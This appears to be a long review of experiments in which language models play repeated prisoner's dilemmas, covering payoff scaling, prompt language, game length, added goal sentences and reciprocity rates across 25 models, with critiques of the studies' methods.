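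| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (appendix) | 64.1 | 64.8 | 63.5 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 57.7 |

Only GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 cooperated much more at the largest multiplier than at the smallest. Average cooperation across the five main models rose by about 10 points between multipliers of 0.1 and 1, which resembles the earlier finding. But Grok alone accounts for about three-quarters of that rise, so the average describes none of the models well.

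All the models' rates varied more across multipliers than chance would explain. The smaller differences are still somewhat uncertain, because the rates moved by up to 4 points when Han and colleagues repeated the Gemini 3.5 games at four multipliers. The effect also appeared on the opening move, before the models had any history to respond to. Grok's opening cooperation varied by 76 points across the ten multipliers, so the numbers in the prompt must have affected it directly.

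The same model could respond in opposite ways in different languages. As the multiplier went from 0.01 to 1, GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rose from 45% to 86% in English and fell from 75% to 55% in French. Cooperation swung most widely in English for four of the five main models. In English, Grok cooperated 14% of the time at a multiplier of 0.01 and almost always at 10.

No language made models cooperative in general, which counts against the early version's loose explanation of such differences by culture. Vietnamese prompts produced the least constant defection of any language in the three open-weight models (10% of classified play), but nearly the most in an older set of FAIRGAME games with four larger models (39%). In the final version, Claude cooperated less in Vietnamese than in any other language, while Grok almost always cooperated in Vietnamese at several multipliers.

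A flaw in the templates may also explain part of the difference. The Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues kept this wording to match the original prompts, and they warn against treating the five templates as translations of a single prompt.

### Selfish players that cooperate

The personality line had strange effects. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often a "cooperative" player cooperated than a "selfish" one. A negative figure means the selfish player cooperated more often.

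| Model | Multipliers of 0.01 and 0.1 | Multipliers of 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

At the two smallest multipliers, Qwen chose Option B about 94% of the time when the prompt called it selfish and about 3% of the time when the prompt called it cooperative. This pattern is almost impossible to see in Qwen's overall cooperation rate, which was just under 50%.

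Han and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the payoff table suggests one possible explanation. If a player reads the numbers as rewards, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the two options swap roles. Mutual A then gives each player 6, mutual B gives each player 2, and choosing B against A gives 10, so Option B becomes the selfish move. A model that misread the table this way but followed its personality would produce Qwen's pattern. The table is easy to misread. Huynh and colleagues described the numbers as payoffs, with 10 as the temptation and 6 as the reward for mutual cooperation, yet still called Option A defection.

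The Arabic and Chinese goal sentences are easy to misread this way, but that can't explain all of Qwen's reversal, since an average of −91 points over five languages requires a large reversal in every one of them. Qwen may also have misread the interrogation story, taking a "cooperative" suspect to be one who cooperates with the police, which in the classic story means betraying the partner.

No direct evidence supports either explanation. Han and colleagues checked that the program scored the options correctly, but this doesn't show that the models understood them. A simple test would be to ask each model to state the penalty for every combination of moves. Without this test, a change in "cooperation" at small multipliers could reflect a change in how a model reads the table rather than in its willingness to help the other player.

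### Reading strategies from moves

A cooperation rate of 50% could come from players who alternate or from a mix of players who always cooperate and players who always defect. To tell these apart, Han and colleagues compared each player's ten moves with four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its previous move if the partner cooperated and switches if the partner defected. When no strategy matched exactly, or several did, a small neural network picked the closest. The team trained the network on artificial games between players with known strategies, some of whom made random errors.

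GPT and Grok moved mainly from constant defection towards constant cooperation as the multiplier grew. The share of Grok's games labelled "always defect" fell from 67% at a multiplier of 0.01 to 9% at 1,000.

The labels are much weaker evidence about reciprocity. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift equally well, because there is no defection to react to. About 95% of the games labelled tit-for-tat, and 97% of those labelled win-stay-lose-shift, matched none of the four strategies exactly. The early version's claim that higher stakes draw models towards reciprocal strategies therefore has weak support.

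A simpler measure is how a move depends on the previous round. In four of the five main models, a partner's cooperation raised the chance of cooperating in the next round by 14 to 24 percentage points, while the model's own cooperation raised it by 28 to 69 points. For Qwen, the partner's cooperation lowered the chance by 10 points, and Qwen's own cooperation raised it by 75. The models mostly repeated their own previous moves, though some of the repetition may come from the personality line, which stayed in the prompt throughout the game.

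### Why evolution favours defection at high stakes

The multiplier can matter in evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. Han and colleagues modeled 100 players who each follow one of the four strategies in the same ten-round game and make the wrong move 5% of the time.

Players sometimes compare their results with someone else's and may copy that person's strategy. The probability of copying is

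1 / (1 + e^(−βλΔ))

where Δ is how much better the other player does per round at the original payoffs, λ is the multiplier and β, set at 0.1, is how strongly payoffs influence copying. Suppose the other player's penalty is 4 points lower per round. The chance of copying is then 51% at a multiplier of 0.1, 60% at 1 and 98% at 10.

Very occasionally, a player tries a different strategy at random. This strategy either dies out or spreads to everyone, and the calculation gives the long-run share of time the population spends on each strategy. When the multiplier is tiny, payoffs barely affect who copies whom, so the population spends about equal time on each of the four strategies. When it is large, a strategy with even a modest advantage usually takes over, and constant defectors have that advantage over players they can exploit.

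| Multiplier | Always defect, evolutionary calculation | Always defect, five main models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.7% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 38.2% | 39.5% |
| 1 | 60.6% | 27.7% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 27.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 28.3% |

The prediction is fairly robust. In all 80 combinations of population size, error rate and β that Han and colleagues tried, defection was more common at the largest multiplier than at the smallest. If nobody makes errors, defection first becomes slightly rarer as the multiplier rises, because a defector can exploit tit-for-tat only once.

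The models moved the other way on average, but this is weak evidence of anything unusual about them. In the formula, λ and β appear only as a product, so raising the stakes has the same effect as making people copy success more reliably, but a model in a ten-round game isn't copying anyone. The early version presented the contrast as falsifying the theory for language models, and the final version withdraws that interpretation. The average is also misleading because the decline in constant defection came from GPT and Grok. In Claude, Gemini 3.5 and Qwen, constant defection was slightly more common when payoffs were multiplied by 1,000 than when they were multiplied by 0.01.

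### Training, small numbers and prison terms

The early version attributed the extra cooperation largely to two causes. Developers train models to be considerate, and this training might have more influence when the penalties are severe. Models also learn from human writing, and the early version assumed that people cooperate more as the consequences grow.

Cooperation fell by 5 to 9 points in Claude and the two Gemini models as the multiplier went from 1 to 1,000. If severe penalties activated a trained concern for others, it should have kept rising. Training may still explain why the models differ from one another. Han and colleagues propose comparing the same open-weight model before and after that training, which would test the idea much more directly.

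Much of the change happened at small multipliers, perhaps because a penalty of 0.2 looks too small to matter. The decimal point doesn't seem to be responsible. Writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed Gemini 3.5's cooperation by only about 1 point, whereas raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 in the three-decimal format changed it by about 10. Grok's cooperation also jumped from 44% to 82% between multipliers of 0.1 and 0.25, even though the penalties at 0.25 (0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5) still include fractions. At that step, some penalties rise above 1, and Claude's and Gemini 3.5's responses to the personality line reverse. Numbers between 0 and 1 often represent probabilities or scores, where higher is usually better, so a model might read penalties in that range as rewards.

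The prison story could affect how a model responds to the multiplier. A model that takes the penalties as years in prison faces at most five weeks when the multiplier is 0.01. At 1,000, the choice is between going free and serving 2,000, 6,000 or 10,000 years, and a person has no reason to prefer 2,000 years to 10,000. Extra years stop mattering, as extra money does when the sums are very large, so a player who takes the story literally can respond to the multiplier without making a mistake. The story and the personality line also stay the same while the numbers change, so a model may give them more weight when the numbers look unimportant.

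### What people do when the stakes rise

No people played this game with these penalties, so the claim that models inherited a human tendency depends on evidence from other experiments. That evidence, which includes Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data on repeated games, gives the claim little support.

Television game shows have offered much larger stakes than laboratories can. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) reports that almost half the contestants on the American show *Friend or Foe* cooperated, and that this rate did not change as the stakes rose from $200 to more than $10,000. On the British show *Golden Balls*, where the stakes averaged over $20,000, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) found surprisingly high cooperation over "big peanuts", their term for sums that would normally matter to people but looked tiny beside the others on the show. On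 both shows, a contestant whose partner defects gets nothing either way, so cooperating costs less than in a true prisoner's dilemma.

Where higher stakes affect people, they seem to reduce cooperation. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (2016) reports three prisoner's dilemma experiments with 479 residents of suburban Tokyo and 162 students. Participants who each faced several different stakes cooperated more when the stakes were lower. Each game showed the models only one payoff table, so experiments in which each person plays for a single amount are probably the closer comparison.

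Related evidence comes from the centipede game, in which players take turns choosing whether to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot or pass and trust the others. *Effects of Financial Incentives on the Breakdown of Mutual Trust* describes earlier work in which three people played repeatedly for unusually high stakes and came close to the play predicted for self-interested players. The number of players and the repetition also differed from the usual game, so the result can't be attributed to the stakes alone.

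A model that simply copied people would therefore cooperate at about the same rate whatever the multiplier, or a little less at high stakes. Han and colleagues add that human responses to stakes usually appear when the sums are large relative to income, whereas the models changed most among amounts that few people would distinguish. The *Golden Balls* result suggests one similarity, since people also judge whether a sum is large by its context. A model that sees a penalty of 0.6 has little to compare it with. Han and colleagues propose a version of the game that ranks the outcomes in words and gives no numbers, which would show how much each model cooperates when there is no scale to interpret.

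## Changing the price of cooperation and the length of the game

A player who wants points has no reason to react when every payoff grows tenfold, but should react when cooperating means giving up more points or when the game is likely to end sooner. Pal and colleagues tested these changes on five models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B), and none responded sensibly to all of them.

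### A strategy in five numbers

Pal and colleagues asked five questions, 50 times each, covering the opening move and the reply to each possible previous round. These are the only situations that a player who looks only at the previous round can face, so the five cooperation rates completely describe that player's strategy, which game theorists call a memory-1 strategy.

Two such strategies also determine the expected course of a game between them. The opening rates give the chance of each first-round outcome, and each outcome gives the chances for the next round. A player's expected points per round are

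w · v · (I − (1 − w)M)⁻¹ · g

where w is the stopping probability, v holds the chances of the four first-round outcomes, M is a table of the chances of moving from one outcome to another, g holds the payoffs and I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up all the future rounds, so nobody has to play them.

The table lists each model's cooperation rates, in percent, below the well-known strategy they most resemble. The payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. "Exploited" means defected against a cooperator.

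| | Opening move | Both cooperated | Partner exploited it | It exploited partner | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiver | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 | 100 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| Grim trigger | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
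| Generous tit-for-tat | 100 | 100 | low | 100 | low |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 |

Forgiver defects only in the round after a partner has exploited it. Win-stay-lose-shift and grim trigger differ only after mutual defection, when win-stay-lose-shift cooperates again. Generous tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move but sometimes cooperates after a defection. GPT-5 falls between Forgiver and win-stay-lose-shift.

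People tend to choose other strategies. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) asked subjects for their strategies and found that most chose always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. They reported in an earlier version (2013) that win-stay-lose-shift was not common. Of the five models, only GPT-4o gave one of the three strategies popular with people.

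*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) reports human rates for the same five situations. In its two-player game, 47% of opening moves were cooperative. Experienced subjects then cooperated 98% of the time after mutual cooperation, 32% after being exploited, 15% after exploiting the partner and 3% after mutual defection. People almost never tried to restart cooperation once both sides had defected, whereas Claude and GPT-5 always did, although the payoffs were different and the human averages mix people with different strategies.

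### Partners and rivals

In Pal and colleagues' analysis, a strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. A partner is a Nash equilibrium strategy that also cooperates fully with a copy of itself. A rival is a strategy that never earns less than its opponent, whatever strategy the opponent uses. "Always defect" is a rival because no opponent can exploit a player who never cooperates.

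If the game never ends, all five strategies in the table are partners. With a stopping probability of 0.01, only GPT-4o's and Llama's are. Claude's strategy fails because it readily restarts cooperation. A constant defector playing against Forgiver earns 5 points, then 1, then 5, then 1, for an average of 3, the same as a cooperator. The defector therefore gains nothing in an endless game but comes out ahead in one that might end, because the 5 comes first. With a stopping probability of 0.5, defecting throughout is worth about 7.3 points and cooperating is worth 6.

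This test is strict, and how badly a strategy fails matters more than whether it fails. Pal and colleagues generated a million random memory-1 opponents and counted how many earned more against each strategy than the strategy earned against itself. At a stopping probability of 0.01, 2% of opponents did so against Claude's strategy, 0.8% against GPT-5's and less than 0.01% against Gemini's.

### Raising the cost

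In the cost experiment, each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and x points if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 + x and the cooperator gets 0. This is equivalent to giving each player x points every round, which they can either keep or give up so that the other player gets 10. Apart from those initial x points, this is what *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) calls the donation game, in which a cooperator bears a cost to give someone else a benefit.

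Putting these payoffs into the grim trigger threshold, (T − R) / (T − P), gives

δ ≥ [(10 + x) − 10] / [(10 + x) − x] = x / 10

where δ is the continuation probability. The result has a simple interpretation. Cooperating costs x now and brings 10 in the next round if there is one, so it pays when 10δ is at least x. Tit-for-tat has the same threshold in this game. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses the same ratio of cost to benefit as the minimum in a donation game between models that can gossip about one another.

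When x is 3, the payoffs are 13, 10, 3 and 0, and the threshold is 0.3, or an average of 1.4 rounds. When x is 9, the payoffs are 19, 10, 9 and 0, and the threshold is 0.9, or an average of ten rounds. At exactly 0.9, cooperating throughout is worth 10 × 10 = 100 points, and defecting is also worth 100, with 19 from the first round and 81 from later rounds. When x is 10, mutual cooperation pays no more than mutual defection, and no strategy can make cooperation the best reply.

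The prompts in this experiment gave the length of the interaction only as "several rounds", so the formula can't determine the cost at which a model should have stopped cooperating. It does imply that cooperation shouldn't rise with x. The table shows the main cases where the models' cooperation rates changed, in percent.

| Model and situation | x = 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
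| Claude, both defected | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini, opening move | 92 | 100 | 80 | 56 | 10 | 28 |
| Gemini, both defected | 72 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, both defected | 94 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5, opening move | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 16 |
| GPT-5, it exploited partner | 64 | 50 | 32 | 12 | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-5, both defected | 98 | 96 | 74 | 44 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama, partner exploited it | 86 | 60 | 10 | 36 | 34 | 94 |
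| Llama, both defected | 96 | 100 | 86 | 72 | 38 | 26 |

Claude played Forgiver at every cost x from 0 to 9. At 10 it changed one answer, choosing to defect after mutual defection, and so played tit-for-tat. It may have been checking whether mutual cooperation paid more than mutual defection and ignoring how much more. Ignoring the size of the difference hurts Claude when x is large. A constant defector averages 5 + x points a round against Forgiver, which is more than the 10 from mutual cooperation once x exceeds 5. When x is 9, the defector would average 14 points and Claude 4.5, half of what Claude would get by defecting too.

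GPT-5 became much less willing to restart cooperation as the cost rose. It approached constant defection only at a cost of 10, where cooperation no longer benefits the pair, though Pal and colleagues describe this as its behavior at very high costs. At a cost of 9, it still opened with cooperation in 48 of 50 answers and always cooperated after both players had cooperated.

Gemini was the only model whose opening move changed much with the cost of cooperating while the game was still a dilemma. GPT-4o switched from win-stay-lose-shift to something close to grim trigger as the cost rose from 1 to 2, and barely changed after that. Llama's tolerance of exploitation rose and fell with no clear pattern, and was highest when cooperation was free and when it was pointless.

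People's opening moves respond strongly to the cost of cooperating. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, subjects in their seventh repeated game with a continuation probability of 0.9 opened with cooperation 87% of the time when the incentives were roughly those at an x of 2. The rate was 70% when the incentives matched an x of 5, and 30% when they were close to an x of 7. Between an x of 2 and an x of 7, Gemini's rate fell from 94% to 56%, while the other four models' rates stayed at 98% or above. The subjects knew how likely the game was to continue and the models didn't, but that difference can't easily explain why four models showed almost no response to cost.

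### Ending the game sooner

For the second test, Pal and colleagues went back to the usual payoffs and added one line stating that the interaction ends after each round with probability w. They set w to 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which give average lengths of 100, 10, 5 and 2 rounds.

Cooperation is sustainable at all four continuation probabilities, though only just at 0.5, which equals the grim trigger threshold. A model that always opens with cooperation therefore isn't necessarily making a mistake. But its response to defection should change with the continuation probability, because a shorter game leaves less time for punishment to work.

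Claude gave the same answers at every value, and Llama played grim trigger in all but two of 1,000 answers. The table shows the other models' main changes, in percent. Pal and colleagues' supplement has two conflicting sets of counts for Gemini and GPT-4o, so some cells have two figures.

| Model and situation | w = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, opening move | 98 | 74 or 90 | 50 or 60 | 20 or 46 |
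| Gemini, both defected | 42 or 48 | 34 or 64 | 20 or 28 | 6 or 12 |
| GPT-4o, both defected | 34 or 82 | 26 or 34 | 54 or 60 | 26 or 56 |
| GPT-5, it exploited partner | 86 | 84 | 78 | 18 |
| GPT-5, both defected | 100 | 98 | 100 | 64 |

Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the expected game got shorter, as theory predicts, but neither reached an equilibrium at any of the four values of w. GPT-5 didn't adapt enough. At a w of 0.5, 74% of the random opponents earned more against GPT-5 than GPT-5 earned against itself, compared with about 5% for Gemini and 100% for Claude.

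Llama used grim trigger regardless of the number, and this was a partner strategy at all four values because its harsh punishment sustains cooperation even in short games. A model can therefore pass the equilibrium test without taking the length of the game into account. GPT-4o's strategy was a partner strategy at every value except 0.5.

After exploiting its partner, Llama cooperated 98% of the time without the added line but never with it, even when the chance of stopping was only 1%. GPT-4o became more cooperative with the line, going from never restarting cooperation after mutual defection to doing so fairly often. An extra 1% chance of stopping can't justify either change, so the models were probably responding to the wording.

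Other experiments also find that models respond oddly to information about the future. Pal and colleagues note that in an earlier study by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 defected in every round once it was told of even a very small stopping probability. In *CoopEval* (2026), changing the continuation probability didn't affect how well repetition sustained cooperation. *Coopshift* (2026) gave models identical records of past play and told them either that this was the final round or that there was a 99% chance of another. The prospect of more rounds raised cooperation in some games and models and lowered it in others. The prompt with the 99% chance also included an instruction to maximize long-run points, so the difference can't be attributed to the expected length alone.

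The models did distinguish a repeated game from a single one. When the prompt said there would be no further interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, Gemini cooperated 16% of the time and Llama always cooperated. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot games. Claude went from no cooperation in a one-round game to full cooperation in a game expected to last two rounds, and it kept cooperating fully in longer games.

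Across thirty games, *Predicting Human Cooperation* (2016) found that the chance of another round was the strongest predictor of whether a person who had just cooperated would do so again. But Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates showed that much of this sensitivity comes with practice. The models had no practice rounds, so Claude's indifference to the chance of another round is closer to a novice's behavior than to an experienced player's.

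### A known last round

Pal and colleagues also had the models play complete games, with the full record of earlier rounds in each prompt. Each model played once against every model, including itself. When the researchers told the models that the interaction would last "at least 10 rounds", every player cooperated in every round.

When the models were told that the game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, and no other model defected at all. GPT-5 beat each of the other models 32 points to 27. Against a copy of itself, it scored 28, 2 points less than it would have scored if both had cooperated throughout.

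Defecting in a known last round earns more points whatever the partner does, so the other four models gave up points by cooperating, with no benefit if points were the only goal. People tend to defect at that point, and Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a collapse of cooperation at the end as typical of games with a fixed number of rounds. GPT-5 wrote out its working before answering, at a high effort setting, which may have helped it identify the last round. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, and it cooperated to the end.

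GPT-5 took only the first step of backward induction. This was reasonable against the other four models, because they were going to cooperate in the last round anyway and defecting earlier would have risked retaliation. People also cooperate in the early rounds of games with a known end, though less than in games with an uncertain one. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared the two directly and found significantly more cooperation when the end was uncertain. The models played the first nine rounds the same way whether the end was known or uncertain.

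Hiding the length of the game seems to be enough to keep models cooperating. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds without being told how many there would be, and their cooperation rate stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. They could also send each other messages, which may have helped.

### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues found that one sentence about the goal changed the models' play more than any cost or stopping probability they tried. They tested nine such sentences with the usual payoffs. The table shows the standard strategy closest to the models' play for six of them.

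| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay-lose-shift | Grim trigger |
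| "Think about winning." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger | Grim trigger |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

When asked to get more points than the other agent, four of the five models defected every round. This followed the instruction correctly, because always defecting is a rival strategy, meaning one that never finishes behind its opponent. But two players who both use it get 1 point each per round, instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Anyone who gives a model a one-line goal for a negotiation or a wargame could get this result without intending it.

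Adding "Maximize your own number of points" had a more surprising effect. The instruction doesn't mention beating anyone, and the original prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points. Yet it made three models defect almost all the time, which earns few points against a partner who retaliates. Pal and colleagues calculated how the five models' strategies under this instruction would score against one another and themselves. Llama averaged about 1.8 points a round, GPT-5 1.5 and the three defectors 1.4. Without the instruction, every model averaged at least 2.9. The models may have read it as a request to be selfish, since it gave them no new information about the payoffs.

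Human subjects may react to a competitive goal in a similar way. An early experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan gave a prize to the "best player" instead of paying subjects in proportion to their points. Subjects cooperated on 19% to 36% of opening moves, depending on the continuation probability. Using later experiments that paid by points, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate 49% to 62% for first-time players in the same game. They suggest the prize as one possible reason for the gap. Another is that Roth and Murnighan's subjects played against a programmed opponent.

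### Which strategy wins?

Pal and colleagues also calculated the results of tournaments between the five models' strategies, one for each of 15 experiments. These were the original experiment, the "Play like a pro" experiment, the four stopping probabilities and the nine costs from 1 to 9. They write that Claude won 12 tournaments and always finished in the top three, and they conclude that Forgiver succeeds among language models. But in their supplement's scores, which include each strategy's games against its own copy, Claude is first or joint first in only seven tournaments and last in two.

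Most of Claude's wins are also very narrow. In the original experiment, GPT-5's total was 14.9793 and Claude's was 14.9792. Four of the models always cooperated with each other, so their different responses to defection didn't affect those games. Their totals differed only because Gemini sometimes defected on the first move.

The results are more informative when the cost of cooperation is high. At a cost of 9, Gemini won with a total of 56.3, and Claude came last with 44.8. When the two met, Gemini averaged 13.6 points a round and Claude 5.0. Gemini also won at a cost of 8 and at a stopping probability of 0.5. Gemini, which adjusted its opening move, therefore did best where cooperation was hard to sustain, while Forgiver did well where it was easy.

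### Answering questions and playing games

Romero and Rosokha (2023) distinguish between asking players for their strategies in repeated games and inferring those strategies from play. Asking has a clear advantage, because a game in which both players always cooperate doesn't show how either would respond to a defection. Asking also seems safe with people, since Dal Bó and Fréchette found in the 2013 version of their work that it had a negligible effect on behavior.

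A model's answers depend on how much history the prompt includes. Pal and colleagues repeated the experiment with the last two rounds in the prompt, which requires 21 questions instead of five. Claude had always cooperated after exploiting its partner when it saw one round, but when it saw two, it did so only if the partner had exploited it in the round before that. It also cooperated with a constant defector every third round instead of every second. The defector would then average 2.3 points a round, less than a cooperator's 3, so the extra round of history removed the weakness in Claude's original strategy.

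Llama became more lenient. It forgave a single defection after mutual cooperation 76% of the time, up from 26%, but never forgave two in a row. A constant defector could average about 3.7 points against it. But *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* found that in human games where moves sometimes went wrong by accident, successful strategies were lenient and didn't retaliate for a first defection. A memory-1 strategy can't do this reliably, because it can't distinguish a first defection from a second.

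*The Memory Curse* (2026) finds that longer histories can reduce models' cooperation, although Llama 3.3 70B was among the models that cooperated consistently. Five answers based on one remembered round may therefore poorly predict how a model would act when given a long history.

The neutral labels L and R probably didn't keep the models from recognising the game either. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o recognised an iterated prisoner's dilemma from a description that didn't name it. When the researchers flipped the payoff table, its first-round defection rate rose from 0% to 70% if it answered directly, but only to 35% if it reasoned first. Its written reasoning relied on what it remembered about the standard game. A model that recognises the game may likewise recall a familiar strategy without checking whether it suits a new cost.

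The models had to reply with a single letter, so their replies contain no reasoning that would show which of these happened. The rule also affected the models differently, because GPT-5 and Gemini could reason before answering, while the other three had to answer at once.

The 50 repetitions add less certainty than they seem to. Pal and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could and fixed the random seed for three models, so a score of 50 out of 50 mostly shows that the same prompt produces the same answer. It is weak evidence of what a slightly different prompt would produce, and adding one line cut Llama's cooperation from 98% to zero. Rewording each question in many ways would test whether a model has a stable strategy better than repeating it does.

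## Returning favours and forgiving betrayals across 25 models

Pal and colleagues inferred their models' strategies mainly by asking how each would respond to a single earlier round. Affonso instead had 25 models from seven developers play whole games, and recorded how they treated partners who had just helped or betrayed them. The dataset covers 38 games and 51,906 trials, each usually ten rounds of one game. Every prompt stated how many rounds there would be.

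Sixteen models, mostly small and cheap, played one another, copies of themselves and scripted opponents such as tit-for-tat, with five trials per pairing. Nine "frontier" models, which cost 10 to 30 times more per trial, faced only the scripted opponents, once each.

### Measuring reciprocity

The reciprocation rate is how often a player cooperates in the round after its partner cooperated. The forgiveness rate is how often it cooperates in the round after its partner defected. In the invented game below, C means cooperate and D means defect. The players in the lower three rows all face the same scripted partner.

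| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| A model | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |

The partner cooperated in rounds 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, so the reciprocation rate depends on the model's moves in rounds 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10. The partner's move in round 10 doesn't count because no round follows it. The model cooperated in five of those six rounds, a reciprocation rate of 83%. The partner defected in rounds 3, 7 and 8, and the model cooperated after one of those defections, so its forgiveness rate is 33%.

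Tit-for-tat scores 100% and 0%. Grim trigger scores 33% and 0%, because it keeps defecting after the partner has gone back to cooperating.

### Reciprocators, grudge-holders and defectors

Affonso sorts the models into four main types, plus two milder kinds of reciprocator for those that fit none of the four. The table gives each model's reciprocation rate, then its forgiveness rate, both in percent.

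| Type | Rule | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Reciprocation above 60, forgiveness below 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 (92.8, 4.5), Sonnet 4.6 (91.7, 4.1), Opus 4.5 (90.4, 4.1), Sonnet 4.5 (88.7, 8.8), GPT-4.1 (72.2, 1.5), Qwen 3.5 Flash (70.7, 7.4), Haiku 4.5 (68.5, 5.1), Haiku 4.5 with reasoning (67.9, 3.7), GPT-5.4 (64.8, 4.8), GPT-4.1 Mini (62.9, 5.6) |
| Grudge-holder | Reciprocation above 60, forgiveness below 3 | Gemini 3 Flash (83.6, 0.3), Gemini 3 Pro (77.5, 2.8), Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.8, 0.4) |
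| Unconditional defector | Reciprocation below 20, forgiveness below 10 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (12.5, 6.1), GPT-5 Mini (10.5, 2.8), GPT-5 Nano (2.1, 1.0) |
| Anti-reciprocator | Forgiveness above reciprocation | Llama 3.3 70B (14.3, 22.2) |
| Moderate reciprocator | Reciprocation of at least 40, but not strict | GPT-4o Mini (67.2, 18.3), DeepSeek V3 (54.8, 8.8), Gemini 2.5 Flash (54.0, 11.1), DeepSeek R1 (50.7, 22.8), Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning (50.1, 6.6), Ministral 14B (48.3, 24.1) |
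| Weak reciprocator | Reciprocation of 20 to 40 | GPT-4.1 Nano (35.0, 5.9), GPT-5.3 (34.0, 1.8) |

For 21 of the 25 models, the reciprocation rate is at least 24 percentage points above the forgiveness rate. Some of that gap may come from models repeating their own moves, since a model that has been cooperating for several rounds is more likely to have a cooperative partner. But a gap as large as Opus 4.6's 88 points is hard to explain unless the model is responding to its partner's moves.

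The line between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is much less convincing. Tit-for-tat, the best-known forgiving strategy, never cooperates straight after a defection, so these rules would class it as a grudge-holder. A real grudge lowers the reciprocation rate, as grim trigger's does in the example. Gemini 3 Pro's rate is lower than the large Claude models', but the model also defected in the last round of every game. A player who returned every favour from a constant cooperator except in the last round would score eight out of nine, or 89%, so part of the apparent grudge is a last-round effect. GPT-4.1 also meets the rule for grudge-holders, though Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

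Llama 3.3 70B's result is the strangest, and other experiments contradict it. Pal and colleagues found that the model always cooperated after mutual cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, it cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma when it answered without reasoning, however much history it saw. One possible cause is that, according to Affonso's supplement, the letter for cooperation could change from one round to the next. This might confuse a model that follows letters instead of payoffs.

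### How wide is the gap in cooperation?

Affonso's main finding is that the models differ little in strategic skill but widely in cooperation. Coordination scores, which reflect how often a model matches its partner's choice when both benefit from matching, run from 0.62 to 0.85. Strategic depth scores run from 0.54 to 0.90 and come from games where a player must anticipate how others think, such as guessing two-thirds of the average guess. Cooperation rates run from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, a 48-fold difference. The standard deviation is 6% of the mean for coordination, 11% for strategic depth and about 52% for cooperation.

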